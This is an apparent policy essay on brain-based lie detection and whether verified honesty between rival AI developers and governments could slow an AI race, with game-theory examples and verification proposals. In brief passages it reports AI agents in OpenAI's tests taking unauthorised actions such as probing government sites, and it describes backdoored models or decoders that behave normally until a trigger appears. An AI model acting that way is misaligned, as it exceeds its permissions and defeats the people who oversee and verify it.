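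Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold the test, scanned Semrau twice in one morning, first with questions about the overbilling and then with questions about a related set of charges. For each question about the charges, a screen told Semrau whether to lie or tell the truth. Laken judged him "not deceptive" in the first scan but "deceptive" in the second. Laken blamed tiredness, repeated the second test two weeks later with shorter questions, and got "not deceptive".

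The judges worried that an examiner could keep testing until he got the answer he wanted. If a test wrongly clears 10% of liars, and its errors are independent, a liar who takes it three times has a 27% chance of passing at least once. Semrau also risked nothing by taking the tests, since the prosecution did not know about the scans and his lawyers would not have had to disclose a failure.

Laken reported accuracies of 86–97% from laboratory studies, but conceded that accuracy was only 71% in one study with a more realistic mock crime. He also testified that the method had a "huge false positive problem", classifying truthful people as liars 60–70% of the time. His volunteers were aged 18 to 50, while Semrau was 63. Nobody knew the error rate for real accusations, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it, because in most such cases only the accused knows whether he is lying.

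Laken also conceded that his result covered Semrau's answers as a whole, so Semrau might have lied in some of the important ones. The result reflected what Semrau believed on the day of the scan, not what he had believed years earlier when he sent the bills, and there was no research on how keeping up a lie for years affects the signal. The jury, which never heard about the scans, convicted him on three counts. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) supported the decision to exclude the scans, at least on what was known at the time.

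### Lies that people choose to tell

Much of the earlier work with these scans had an obvious weakness, because the experimenter told people when to lie. In *Sex, Lies and fMRI*, for example, participants answered 120 questions, each under an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The experimenter knew which answers would be false, so nobody was deceived, and participants who lied were doing what they had agreed to do. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses*, make the same criticism of deception research in general.

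Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, let their 33 participants decide whether to lie. Each participant saw two ways of dividing money with a stranger, such as $10 for herself and $7 for the stranger, or the reverse. The stranger would choose between them without seeing the amounts. The participant could tell the stranger truthfully which option would earn the stranger more, or lie and probably get the larger share.

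A program trained on other participants' scans was then given one averaged image of a person's lies and one of her honest messages, and it told them apart 78.8% of the time. But making these averages requires knowing which messages were lies, which an investigator wouldn't know. On single choices, the program rated a lie as more likely to be deceptive than an honest message only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

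The researchers also ran a second version of the game with the same amounts of money. This time the participant could say only "I prefer that you choose option A", which might be selfish but was not a lie. The program responded about as strongly to selfish choices in this game as to lies in the first, and it couldn't distinguish a lie from an honest selfish message. Much of the apparent signal of deception evidently came from something else, such as self-interest or unease about breaking a social norm.

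This would be a serious problem for the head of an AI laboratory. If she honestly told a regulator that she wanted to release her model early to beat a competitor, the test might classify her as a liar. Lee and colleagues partly fixed this by training the program to detect lies while penalising it for reacting to honest selfishness. It could then separate lies from honest selfish messages 53.3% of the time. The scans therefore seem to contain some trace of deception itself, but it is far too faint to use on an individual.

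EEG headbands have the same difficulty, and their signal is poorer. In *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 27 people, who each lied on instruction for about 75 seconds and told the truth for another 75. Their program classified 66.7% of sessions correctly when tested on people whose recordings it had not been trained on. That figure may be too high, because the researchers used the test sessions to set the dividing line between truth and lies. The accuracy index, which doesn't depend on the dividing line, was 0.58.

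A different program scored 99.94% when its training data included other recordings of the people it was tested on. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of a working lie detector. The score was calculated on thousands of short, overlapping pieces of recordings, which came from only about five sessions because the researchers kept back a tenth of the 54 sessions for the final test. The first thing to check in a claim of near-perfect lie detection is whether the test included people who were not in the training data.

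Some newer work uses lies that people chose to tell. *Bi-GRU Based Deception Detection using EEG Signals* (2025), for example, uses a dataset of spontaneous lies because many earlier datasets contained only forced ones. This makes the lies more natural but does not raise the stakes. Kim and colleagues told their volunteers that failing the test would cost them the equivalent of about $30, and then paid everyone in full, whereas a laboratory head might stand to lose her company.

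High stakes may change the brain activity that a lie detector measures, as well as a person's motive to deceive. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, participants committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a scanner. They believed that a lie detector was on for part of the time and off for the rest. Activity in two brain areas rose when they lied, but only while they thought the detector could catch them. If believing in a detector changes the brain's response, the threat of prison or ruin could change it much more, but no ethics committee would let researchers test this on volunteers. Real investigations have high stakes, but investigators seldom learn for certain who was lying, so they can't measure how accurate their test was.

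### When there is no lie to find

People can deceive without saying anything false. The laboratory head might truthfully say that her staff tested the model for months and found nothing alarming, but leave out that they skipped the tests it was most likely to fail. A detector that looked for conflict between a statement and the truth could miss this deception.

A detector of the intention to deceive might do better. In the game studied in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, a player could deceive an opponent by telling the truth if she expected not to be believed. The researchers counted this as deception and argue that patterns of brain activity can reveal it. That is encouraging, but finding a pattern by comparing many trials of a simple game does not yet show that it can detect deception in one person's carefully worded statement.

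Self-deception is even harder to detect. The head has money and reputation at stake in the model, and over several months she may talk herself into believing that it is safe by giving a little less weight to each bad result. By the time an examiner scans her, she is sincere. Semrau, similarly, may have known in 2003 that his bills were too high but come to believe, by his scans in 2009 and 2010, that the codes had only confused him.

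A recognition test has an advantage here, because it doesn't depend on what the person now believes. If the head denied having seen an internal warning, investigators could show her its code name among invented ones. A stronger response to the real name would suggest that she knew it, whatever she had since persuaded herself about the risk. But the investigators would need to know that the warning existed, and the test would be worthless if she had since learned the name from newspapers or colleagues.

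The wording of the question also matters. An answer to "Is your model safe?" is likely to be neither clearly true nor clearly false. The National Research Council raised this problem with screening questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Without clear criteria, someone can think she is lying while giving an accurate answer, or the reverse. "Did the model disable its monitoring in the March test?" is a much better question for a lie detector, though checking the test log would be a better way to answer it than any scan.

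Lie detection is least suited to questions about the future. The Council considered screening job applicants even harder than screening employees, because it uses answers about past behaviour to predict behaviour of a different kind. Testing the head's promise to withdraw a dangerous model has the same weakness, because she can make the promise sincerely and still break it.

### Whether thought-to-text would help

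All these tests measure only arousal, recognition or effort. A thought decoder would produce sentences, which can reveal what a person is hiding as well as that she is hiding something. If it decoded the head's silent thought "I hope nobody asks about the April test", an investigator would learn far more than from a raised pulse.

The commenter on Keller's essay who expected a headband to read only deliberately chosen words also doubted that it would catch deception, arguing that such devices are very narrow and the brain is very adaptive. The leak of silent speech that Kunz and colleagues found is only weak evidence against this, because their participants were speaking silently on cue.

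The commenter's doubt is stronger about training, because the chats that Conduit records have no labels showing which statements are lies. Conduit could record volunteers who had been asked to lie, but it would then face the same problem as the researchers who used instructed lies. It would have to show that its decoder worked on lies that people chose to tell and on people it had never recorded, and that it could tell a liar from someone who was only selfish or nervous.

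Investigators could skip the lie detector and read the decoded transcript for admissions, but the decoder's error rate would have to be very low. If it turned an innocent thought into an incriminating sentence once in a thousand times, an honest person would have a 63% chance of at least one false admission over a thousand sentences, which is not many for a day of thinking. Giving the decoder's language model the details of the case would make it more accurate on a guilty person's thoughts, but also more likely to produce false admissions from an innocent person's.

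Even a correct transcript would not show whether a suspect committed the crime, since someone under investigation will think about it either way. The transcript would be more useful as a lead. If it mentioned an undisclosed test in April, investigators could ask the laboratory for that month's records, which would show whether the test had taken place.

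## What verified honesty between people could do for AI safety

No current lie detection test comes close to working on frightened people, practised liars and anyone with a great deal to lose. Even a perfect test would do little for AI safety if the danger of AI development did not come from dishonesty.

Advocates of verified honesty start from distrust. Harari (2025), in *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, reports that most developers agree they should be more cautious, but fear that a more ruthless competitor would then get there first. The argument has four premises:

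1. Developers and governments race partly because each expects the others to race.
2. They don't know what the others intend, or whether the others are keeping their promises.
3. A reliable test of honesty would tell them.
4. Once they trusted each other, they would hold back.

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden writes that if lie detection were accurate, some people could decide to keep a commitment and use the technology to make it credible, which might help rivals coordinate. Carl Shulman also discussed the lack of trust between rival states when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, but he wants to verify AI systems instead of people because he thinks AI could become more transparent than humans. One commenter on Decker's essay argues more broadly that distrust does huge damage in many areas of life and that reliable lie detection would reduce it, often to the benefit of honest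 people with little power.

The first premise is plausible, but distrust is only one reason to race. Companies also want revenue and prestige. The head of a laboratory may think that her rival is sincere but careless, and she will then want to finish first even if he passes a lie detector test.

### A game with two laboratories

Suppose the laboratory head has a competitor whose model is about as advanced as hers. Each can either restrain (delay release until outside testers have finished) or race. The table shows her payoffs in arbitrary units, and her rival's mirror them.

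| | He restrains | He races |
|---|---|---|
| She restrains | 4 | 0 |
| She races | 3 | 2 |

She does best if both restrain, since the testers then have time to find faults in both models and neither company loses customers to the other. She does worst if she waits and he doesn't. If p is the probability that he restrains, her average payoffs are

restraining: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

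Restraint pays only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p has to be more than 2/3.

If she thinks he is equally likely to race or restrain, she should race, for an average of 2.5 instead of 2. Now he promises to restrain and takes a test that clears 90% of honest people and 10% of liars. If he passes, and if honest people keep their promises, the probability that he will restrain rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

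Restraint is then worth 3.6 to her and racing 2.9, so the test has given her enough reason to stop racing. She was racing only because she didn't trust him.

A test can also destroy trust. If she had started out 80% confident in him, she would have shown restraint without a test. If he then took one and failed, her confidence would fall to 31% and she would race, even though one honest person in ten fails the test.

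The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release would capture most of the market. Racing then has an expected payoff of 5p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraining for any probability p. Even if she were certain that he would restrain, she would get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining. He has the same incentive, so a lie detector would only confirm that both intend to race.

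An analysis in *War on the Rocks* warns that verification can't create a mutual interest in restraint where none exists. At the other extreme, two sides may have so little reason to cheat that they hardly need to check. *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange about arms control, gives the example of the Moscow Treaty of 2002. Even American conservatives saw no need for special verification procedures, because they judged the United States and Russia both wanted fewer warheads anyway.

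Penalties can turn the second game back into the first. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a laboratory that raced while its rival held back, and the fine was 4, racing alone would be worth 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average. Trust would then matter again, but only because somebody was inspecting laboratories and could punish them.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is confidence that the other side will cooperate. The other four are a larger gain if both sides cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result if everybody cheats.

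Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, argues that the United States could probably tolerate the loss from slowing down alone, because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a lead of a few months. Parrack thinks most of the danger comes from combinations of misfortunes, such as export controls failing during a slowdown. A country with a secure advantage loses less by restraining alone, so it needs less proof of its rival's honesty. In the first game, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 would lower the confidence needed from two-thirds to a half.

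### Promises that depend on the other side

Few AI lab heads would promise to hold back no matter what their rivals did. A more realistic promise is "I will hold back if I expect you to." Two lab heads could make this promise sincerely, pass the test and still race, because neither expects the other to hold back.

They can avoid this by making the promise depend on something both can observe. Each could say, "I will restrain if we both make this promise and both pass the test." Then neither has to guess what the other expects. With the 90% test, two honest heads would both pass 81% of the time. Otherwise the promise would lapse, but a mistake by the machine would not leave either of them restraining alone.

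A promise of this kind might work even when a head who races alone gets 5. Two heads who keep the agreement get 4 each, and two who race get 2 each, so each has a good reason to become someone who keeps her word, provided that the other can tell. The philosopher David Gauthier argued along these lines in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and Finnveden's suggestion that some people could decide to keep a commitment relies on the same ability. But once her rival has committed himself, a head gains 1 by breaking her promise. The test would have to show that she will resist that temptation later, which is much harder than showing that she means what she says today.

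The technology would also make threats more credible. The head of an AI company could prove that he would release an untested model unless his competitor withdrew from the market. Finnveden worries about this kind of brinkmanship, and recalls that President Kennedy put the risk of war in the Cuban missile crisis at "between 1 in 3 and even". He summarises the usual advice from game theory as committing to something crazy before the opponent does. A bluff leaves both sides room to retreat, but if two leaders had each proved that they would carry out incompatible threats, either one would have to back down from a sincere commitment or both would carry out their threats.

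### Between the promise and the act

The rival needs to know what the laboratory will do, which its head's sincerity only partly determines. Suppose he is 90% sure that she is sincere, and that she has a 90% chance of staying in her job and, if she stays, a 90% chance of not changing her mind. The probability that she is sincere, stays and sticks to her plan is 0.9³ = 0.73, a little above the two-thirds he needs. If there is also a 10% chance that her staff or board will circumvent her decision, the probability falls to 0.66, just below two-thirds, and he should race.

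An institution's promise can outlast the person who made it. Finnveden suggests the US Congress could pass a law that makes promises to other countries, such as not to use powerful AI to violate their sovereignty. He admits these promises would be hard to enforce, but thinks they would still make the promised behaviour more likely. A later Congress could repeal the law, but would have to do so openly. A new president would have less reason to honour a predecessor's sincere intentions.

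Leaders and negotiators can also be honest but badly informed. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told other members that Cuban defectors had flown the planes that bombed Cuba's airfields. His government had sent the planes and had not told him the truth, so he would have passed a perfect lie detector. A government that expected its negotiators to face lie detectors would have good reason to send people who knew very little.

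Both sides must also trust the device. Each would suspect a machine the other had built, and examining it might not help. Shulman points out that Russia or China could not find every hidden flaw in a program as large as Windows, and that developers can train an AI model to behave normally until it receives a special stimulus. A thought decoder is an AI model, so its makers might secretly train it to clear anyone who thought of a particular phrase. If each side used its own machine, the person tested would have to let a hostile government read her brain. The two sides could build one jointly, but they would still have to agree that it was good enough. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* argues that judgements of "adequacy" and "trust" are political and subjective, and that technology can barely affect them.

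Even honest people have reason to refuse mind-reading if they have secrets to protect. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security whenever checking compliance also reveals weaknesses.

 

A laboratory head who lets a rival's machine read her thoughts may reveal how her model works or where its security is poor, so refusing is only weak evidence that she is dishonest. If 60% of honest laboratory heads and 90% of dishonest ones would refuse, a refusal lowers the probability that she is honest from 50% to 40%. A machine that gave only a yes or no to an agreed question would leak less than a transcript of her thoughts, and she would have less of an excuse to refuse it.

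### When knowing more makes a race worse

Even a test that everybody trusted could do harm by revealing the wrong facts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows how, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

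A safe victory is worth 1 to the team that wins and 1 − e to the other, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by d. The other team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − d, which would earn it about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

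s − d > s(1 − e), or s > d/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1. With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1 (d = 0.1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

Two teams have less reason to cut corners on safety when neither knows its own capability or the other's. With complete enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. When they know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

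This information is about capability, whereas the two heads in the earlier game needed to know each other's intentions. An honesty test could reveal either. Asking a rival whether he will wait for the safety testers may make the race less reckless, while asking how soon his model will be ready may make it more so. These questions are hard to separate, because someone who checks that a laboratory has slowed down will usually learn how far it has got.

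Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a less gloomy result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that rivals who learn each other's capabilities take more risks if they are close and fewer if they are far apart. Both effects appear in the simple case above, where knowledge makes the leader safer whenever its lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Whether a test would help may therefore depend on how close the race is, which the parties may not know until they have taken the test.

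### Testing people before they gain power

A country or company could test its own candidates for powerful posts rather than its rivals. Decker notes that American agencies already use the polygraph to screen people for classified work, and he thinks the country is lucky that the polygraph works badly. *Reduce AGI risks using modern lie detection technology*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using brain scans to question researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It suggests that accuracy could exceed 99%, but its example is a claim by No Lie MRI, a company in the lie-detection business.

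Its sample questions vary in quality. "Are you a spy?" is reasonable, because a spy knows the answer. "Would you respect democratic values if AGI gave you great power?" requires candidates to predict their own behavior, so a sincere yes may turn out to be wrong. A test would be better at catching candidates who already plan to seize power than those who would be corrupted by it later.

The case for testing leaders may become stronger as AI improves. A leader who wants to overthrow a government today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Finnveden points out that AI systems trained to obey certain people without question would remove this protection, so the intentions of those people would matter more. Candidates who don't yet hold office have fewer state secrets to protect, so they have less excuse to refuse testing. But existing leaders would probably control the test,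 and they might use it to select for loyalty to themselves.

An employer can also make any one person's intentions matter less. Finnveden suggests background checks, protection for whistleblowers and a rule that several people must approve access to the most sensitive systems. Suppose 5% of candidates would misuse a powerful model. Screening with the 90% test would reduce the share of misusers among those hired to about 0.6%, but would also turn away a tenth of the honest candidates. If two independently chosen people had to approve each use, the chance that both were misusers would be 0.25%, even without the test. The rule is much weaker if a misuser can choose her own colleague, so an employer might sensibly use both methods.

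A poor test can also change how people treat each other. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Lie detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* describes an experiment in which people could use an algorithm that detected lies with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for people. Only about a third chose to use it, but those who did made accusations far more often, especially when the algorithm flagged a statement as a lie. People usually hesitate to call somebody a liar, partly because a false accusation harms both of them, and a machine may weaken that restraint. A laboratory that tested its staff every month might catch a spy but lose the trust that makes engineers willing to report their own mistakes.

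### Checking what laboratories do

Outsiders can often check whether a laboratory has kept a promise without knowing what anyone was thinking. The Center for Humane Technology argues that nuclear rivals could not trust each other's promises until technology let them verify the facts, and that AI needs something similar. Its examples are the number of warheads, the amount of enriched uranium and the purpose of a nuclear device. The first two are physical quantities, and inspectors can investigate the third through the device's design and use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews agreements on non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans, which likewise restrict what states build, hold or explode.

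The simplest check for AI is an audit, in which an outsider reads the test records, interviews staff and repeats some of the tests. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can watch managers make decisions. Finnveden's *Project ideas* (Forethought, 2024), a companion article on knowledge and trust, recommends third-party auditors and good whistleblower policies because people may not believe what laboratories say about their own models. It also notes that a government with its own AI expertise could repeat important experiments, or even whole training runs, though companies would have to release enough information without giving away trade secrets.

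Computing hardware offers another check, because training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check the record against the fingerprints. They would also track who owned the chips, so that a developer could not easily train a model on undeclared ones. The method needs cooperation from chip makers and access to data centres, but it would not depend on the honesty of the executives involved.

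Checking a rival state's most advanced model would be harder. Shulman explains that the country that is behind may not be able to assess the model independently, and the leading country may refuse to hand it over because the model is its main source of bargaining power. He suggests letting the weaker country's AI question the stronger country's AI under strict rules, with experiments recorded on video and answers checked for consistency. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker system might catch a stronger one in a lie. This is still an idea for research, and the questioning could miss hidden instructions in the stronger model.

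Inspectors may also miss an undeclared site. Intelligence agencies have a record of finding large secret operations, but an honesty test could help too. Inspectors could ask a witness, "Do you know of another data centre where your company trains models?" This is a specific question about the present, and a witness who knows of one would have to lie to hide it.

Even so, the test would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, of whom 50 work on a secret training run, and inspectors question 200 staff at random. On average, five of those 200 would be working on the secret run. The 90% test would flag about 24 people, of whom only four or five would be lying. At a laboratory with no secret project, it would flag about 20. Chance could easily produce a difference of four, so the inspectors would learn almost nothing. If the test flagged only one honest person in a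 thousand, several positive results would be strong evidence of a secret project.

### The promises of September 2026

Several recent promises show which facts outsiders now need. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

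On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

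That month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents in its tests and training had behaved in ways it had not authorised. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

| Promise | What outsiders need to know | What could show it |
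|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether the evaluators can see the important models and decisions | Records of their access, and freedom to publish complaints |
| White House accord | Whether the auditor is independent and the controls work | Published audits and tests of the controls |
| Channel between the United States and China | Whether each side reports serious incidents promptly | Comparison with incidents that others discover |
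| OpenAI's pause | Whether training has stopped, and whether its leaders are confident in the safeguards before it resumes | Computing records for the first, and perhaps an honesty test for the second |

Most of these promises concern access, procedures and events that leave records. None limits how fast companies or countries may develop AI, so there isn't yet a mutual promise of restraint for a lie detector to verify. If rivals did agree to slow down, the timing would matter. Shulman expects a pause to achieve far more once AI can automate much of its own improvement, when two years for safety work instead of two months could make an enormous difference. He fears that a voluntary pause too early would use up the opportunity for a later one. A lie detector that only helped rivals agree sooner could therefore help them slow down too early.

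OpenAI's condition for resuming is the closest to what a lie detector measures, because it depends on confidence, which is a state of mind. If executives announced that the safeguards were good enough, a reliable test could show whether they privately doubted it. That would be valuable if they were under pressure to restart, but evaluators would still have to test the safeguards directly.

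## The objection that mind reading helps rulers most

If a test could show whether a company's executives doubted their own safeguards, a president could also use it to find out which of his generals doubted him. Keller thinks dictators would gain more from mind reading than anyone else, and asks people not to build it, fund it or sell recordings of their brains to those who do. Decker reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different argument.

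### What a ruler would gain

Keller accepts that mind reading would make people more productive, and expects this benefit to be equal for everyone who can get the device. But the ability to detect disloyalty would benefit some people much more than others. Friends who enjoy working on a project together would have little use for it. Managers at a large company would like to know who is thinking of leaving, and a crime boss would like to know who is about to help the police. A dictator needs it most, since one disloyal general can overthrow or kill him.

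Dictators are vulnerable because they can deal with only so many rebels at once. Their opponents can win by rising together, but asking a colleague whether he shares your doubts is dangerous, so people who all dislike the ruler may each think they are alone. Once a few of them show their opposition, others learn that they are not alone, and the revolt can spread quickly. Keller calls this an information cascade.

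A simple example of what sociologists call a threshold model shows how fragile a cascade of refusals can be. Suppose a ruler orders ten officers to fire on a crowd, and all ten privately dislike him. One will refuse whatever the others do, another will refuse once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to an officer who will refuse only after the other nine. The first refusal then leads all ten to refuse. If a scan had found the officer who needed only one colleague's example, and the ruler had replaced him with a loyal man, one officer would refuse and the other nine would obey, although eight of those nine dislike the ruler. In a real army many officers would be about equally ready to refuse, so the ruler would have to remove more of them, but he could find them before they had spoken to one another.

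Decker thinks a ruler could ignore the public and scan only his security forces. Authoritarian states can already suppress crowds, he argues, and protests bring them down only when the security forces won't shoot. But these states can't watch everyone who is powerful enough to replace the leader, so they have officials monitor each other to keep anyone from holding enough power for a coup. A loyalty scanner would let the leader pick people he could trust instead.

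This also makes the task much smaller. If a decoder needed ten hours of recordings from each person, as Brain2Qwerty did, a government could train it on 5,000 officers with 50,000 hours of recordings. Conduit says it collected 10,000 hours in six months.

Schindler's case supports Decker's point. Keller describes how Schindler spent his fortune on construction and the black market, buying food for his Jewish workers and luxuries for corrupt officials. The authorities investigated him and caught some of the people he bribed. He depended on officials who were hiding something from their superiors, so scanning those officials could have exposed him even if he was never scanned himself. Keller also mentions Polish and Egyptian soldiers who were unwilling to fire on protesters, and officials who seem to have deliberately overlooked the forged papers of people escaping Yugoslavia as it broke up.

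### From willing users to unwilling ones

Nobody at Conduit proposes to build a loyalty scanner, so Keller's argument also has to assume that a technology built for willing users will reach governments that use it on unwilling ones. In his imagined 2030, Chinese generals and company founders wear a headband for work like everyone else, and they periodically take a dull quiz on Xi Jinping Thought. A reading that shows too much sympathy for a foreign country alerts the counter-intelligence service, and one that shows too much dislike of the leader leads to re-education or worse.

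Crude precedents already exist. Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* describes a school in Jinhua, China, that tried EEG headbands in 2019 to monitor pupils' concentration and sent reports to their parents. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that dozens of Chinese factories and businesses were monitoring workers' emotions with brain sensors. A scientist told the newspaper that the devices caused some discomfort at first, but workers got used to them. These devices could read very little, and the reports don't establish that they worked, but the reports do suggest that people may accept wearing a headband at work or school.

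Keller expects the technology to spread through trained employees, datasets and suppliers, even if the company that developed it keeps its promises. His example is IBM, which sold policing software in China that he says was used to persecute the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. IBM later cut ties and tried to stop the software's distribution, but could not undo what it had done.

Rafferty (2021), a paper on brain-computer interfaces and totalitarianism, argues that this technology would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Governments can limit access to enriched uranium, but current interfaces need no especially rare material. They are also meant for ordinary customers, so a foreign government could buy one and take it apart to copy it. Some governments may also develop the technology themselves. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, told WBUR (2024) that China is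 investing heavily in brain-computer interfaces and in ways to disable or spy on brains.

### How accurate a loyalty test must be

A ruler could use a test that would be far too inaccurate for a court. If 100 of his 10,000 officers are disloyal, a test that is 90% accurate flags 1,080 officers, of whom 90 are actually disloyal, as in the earlier example of an employer screening staff. An employer in a democracy could hardly punish everyone flagged, but a dictator might keep them all away from sensitive commands. About one in 900 of the remaining officers would then be disloyal, compared with one in 100 before. He would lose able officers and give many loyal ones a reason to hate him, but a ruler who fears a coup may accept that.

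One reader of Decker's essay asked why a dictator would want lie detection when he already has methods of coercion that don't depend on the truth. Coercion can make people obey and confess, but even a loyal officer may confess under torture, so the ruler still doesn't know whom to trust. He also needs other people to carry out the coercion, and they are the people Decker expects him to scan.

People can defeat current decoders, which may seem reassuring. Once their fMRI decoder worked, Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth asked volunteers in the scanner to name animals or silently tell themselves a different story instead of attending to the one they were hearing. *Scientific American* reports that with either tactic, the decoder could not recover the story being played or anything about what the volunteers were thinking.

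An unreadable scan protects the content of someone's thoughts, but it may not protect the person. If loyal officers produce readable scans, a ruler can treat an unreadable one as a failed loyalty test. To be safe, a disloyal officer would need a scan that looked loyal. He could try to fake one, though nobody has shown whether this is possible, or he could try to become sincerely loyal. In Keller's scenario, the officials all have strategies for staying fond enough of the leader.

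### Replies to the argument

Readers of the two essays raised several objections in the comments, and these bear on different premises.

One reader doubted that mind reading would make revolution much harder, because a competent dictatorship can already stop people from communicating and organising. This is a good reply to the claim that revolts would succeed without a mind reader, but it is weaker against Decker, who agrees that dictatorships can control the public but worries about the elite.

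History gives some support to that worry. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in Econlib (2005) that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. Men who had served under Stalin and Mao made these changes. If the two rulers had been able to read their subordinates' minds, they could have removed anyone who was privately waiting to do things differently.

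Plotters might also use mind reading, to check whether an officer is an informer before they recruit him. But they would need a device that the government had not tampered with, and the recordings would be evidence against them. They would also have to persuade people to take the test in secret, whereas a ruler can openly order his officers to take one.

Other readers challenged the claim that rulers would gain most. One thought the United States was democratic enough to use the technology to examine political candidates and expose corruption. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* similarly imagines limiting accurate lie detection to random tests of government officials, who would be asked about illegal influences on their work. In this scenario, anyone who objected could choose a different career.

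A sceptical reader replied that powerful people would refuse, citing state or commercial secrets, or use a device they had adjusted themselves. Another asked how many voters would change their minds about Donald Trump if he failed a test, and how many would decide that the test was faulty. Both objections are plausible, and they also apply to tests that don't read minds. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* proposes hard-to-cheat measures of malevolent traits for political candidates, civil servants and staff at AI companies. A reader of that proposal expected the measures to work best in large organisations that control promotions, and worst in elections, where nobody can enforce the test. If so, leaders can test their subordinates much more easily than the public can test its leaders, which is the imbalance that Keller fears.

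Mind reading could also help people with no power, such as prisoners convicted of crimes they did not commit. One commenter complained that Keller hadn't seriously considered these people, or the victims of criminals whom a test would catch. The criticism is fair, though how much a test would help depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose 5% of the prisoners who ask for a test are innocent. If a prisoner passes a test that is 90% accurate for both the guilty and the innocent, the probability that he is innocent rises from 5% to 32%. That would be a strong reason to reopen his case, but not to release him. A voluntary test also becomes less voluntary as it spreads, because once innocent prisoners routinely accept, a prisoner who refuses looks guilty.

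Another reply, from one of Decker's readers, is that in many contexts the Fourth and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution, which restrict searches and forbid compelled self-incrimination, already protect Americans from having their minds read without consent. These protections are valuable, but they don't help people in dictatorships. They are also weaker for officials than for suspects, because a government can make a test a condition of employment, as American agencies already do with the polygraph. Decker asks whether readers would want a president able to scan everyone for personal loyalty to him above the Constitution, and a president could do much of that scanning through hiring and promotion.

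Lastly, some readers accepted that the technology would spread but thought building it openly was safer. One expected somebody to invent it anyway, and preferred that everyone know about it before governments could deploy it, so that people had time to resist. Rafferty considers a related strategy of encouraging good headsets that only read, in the hope that satisfied customers won't want implants that also write. Rafferty doubts this is reliable, because good headsets might instead create demand for more powerful devices.

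Openness does help people prepare. For example, Tang and Huth published their results on resisting the decoder. But their experiment needed only a few volunteers, and researchers can study defences without building the largest possible dataset. Open release is also of limited use to an officer whose government orders him to wear a headband, even if he understands how the headband works.

### Lie detectors and general mind readers

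Some people in this debate would accept a reliable lie detector but reject a machine that could read thoughts in general. One commenter thought lie detection was probably good but was very uncertain. He expected general mind reading to have similar benefits and drawbacks, and also to make people easier to manipulate, whether by an AI system or by a small group seeking power.

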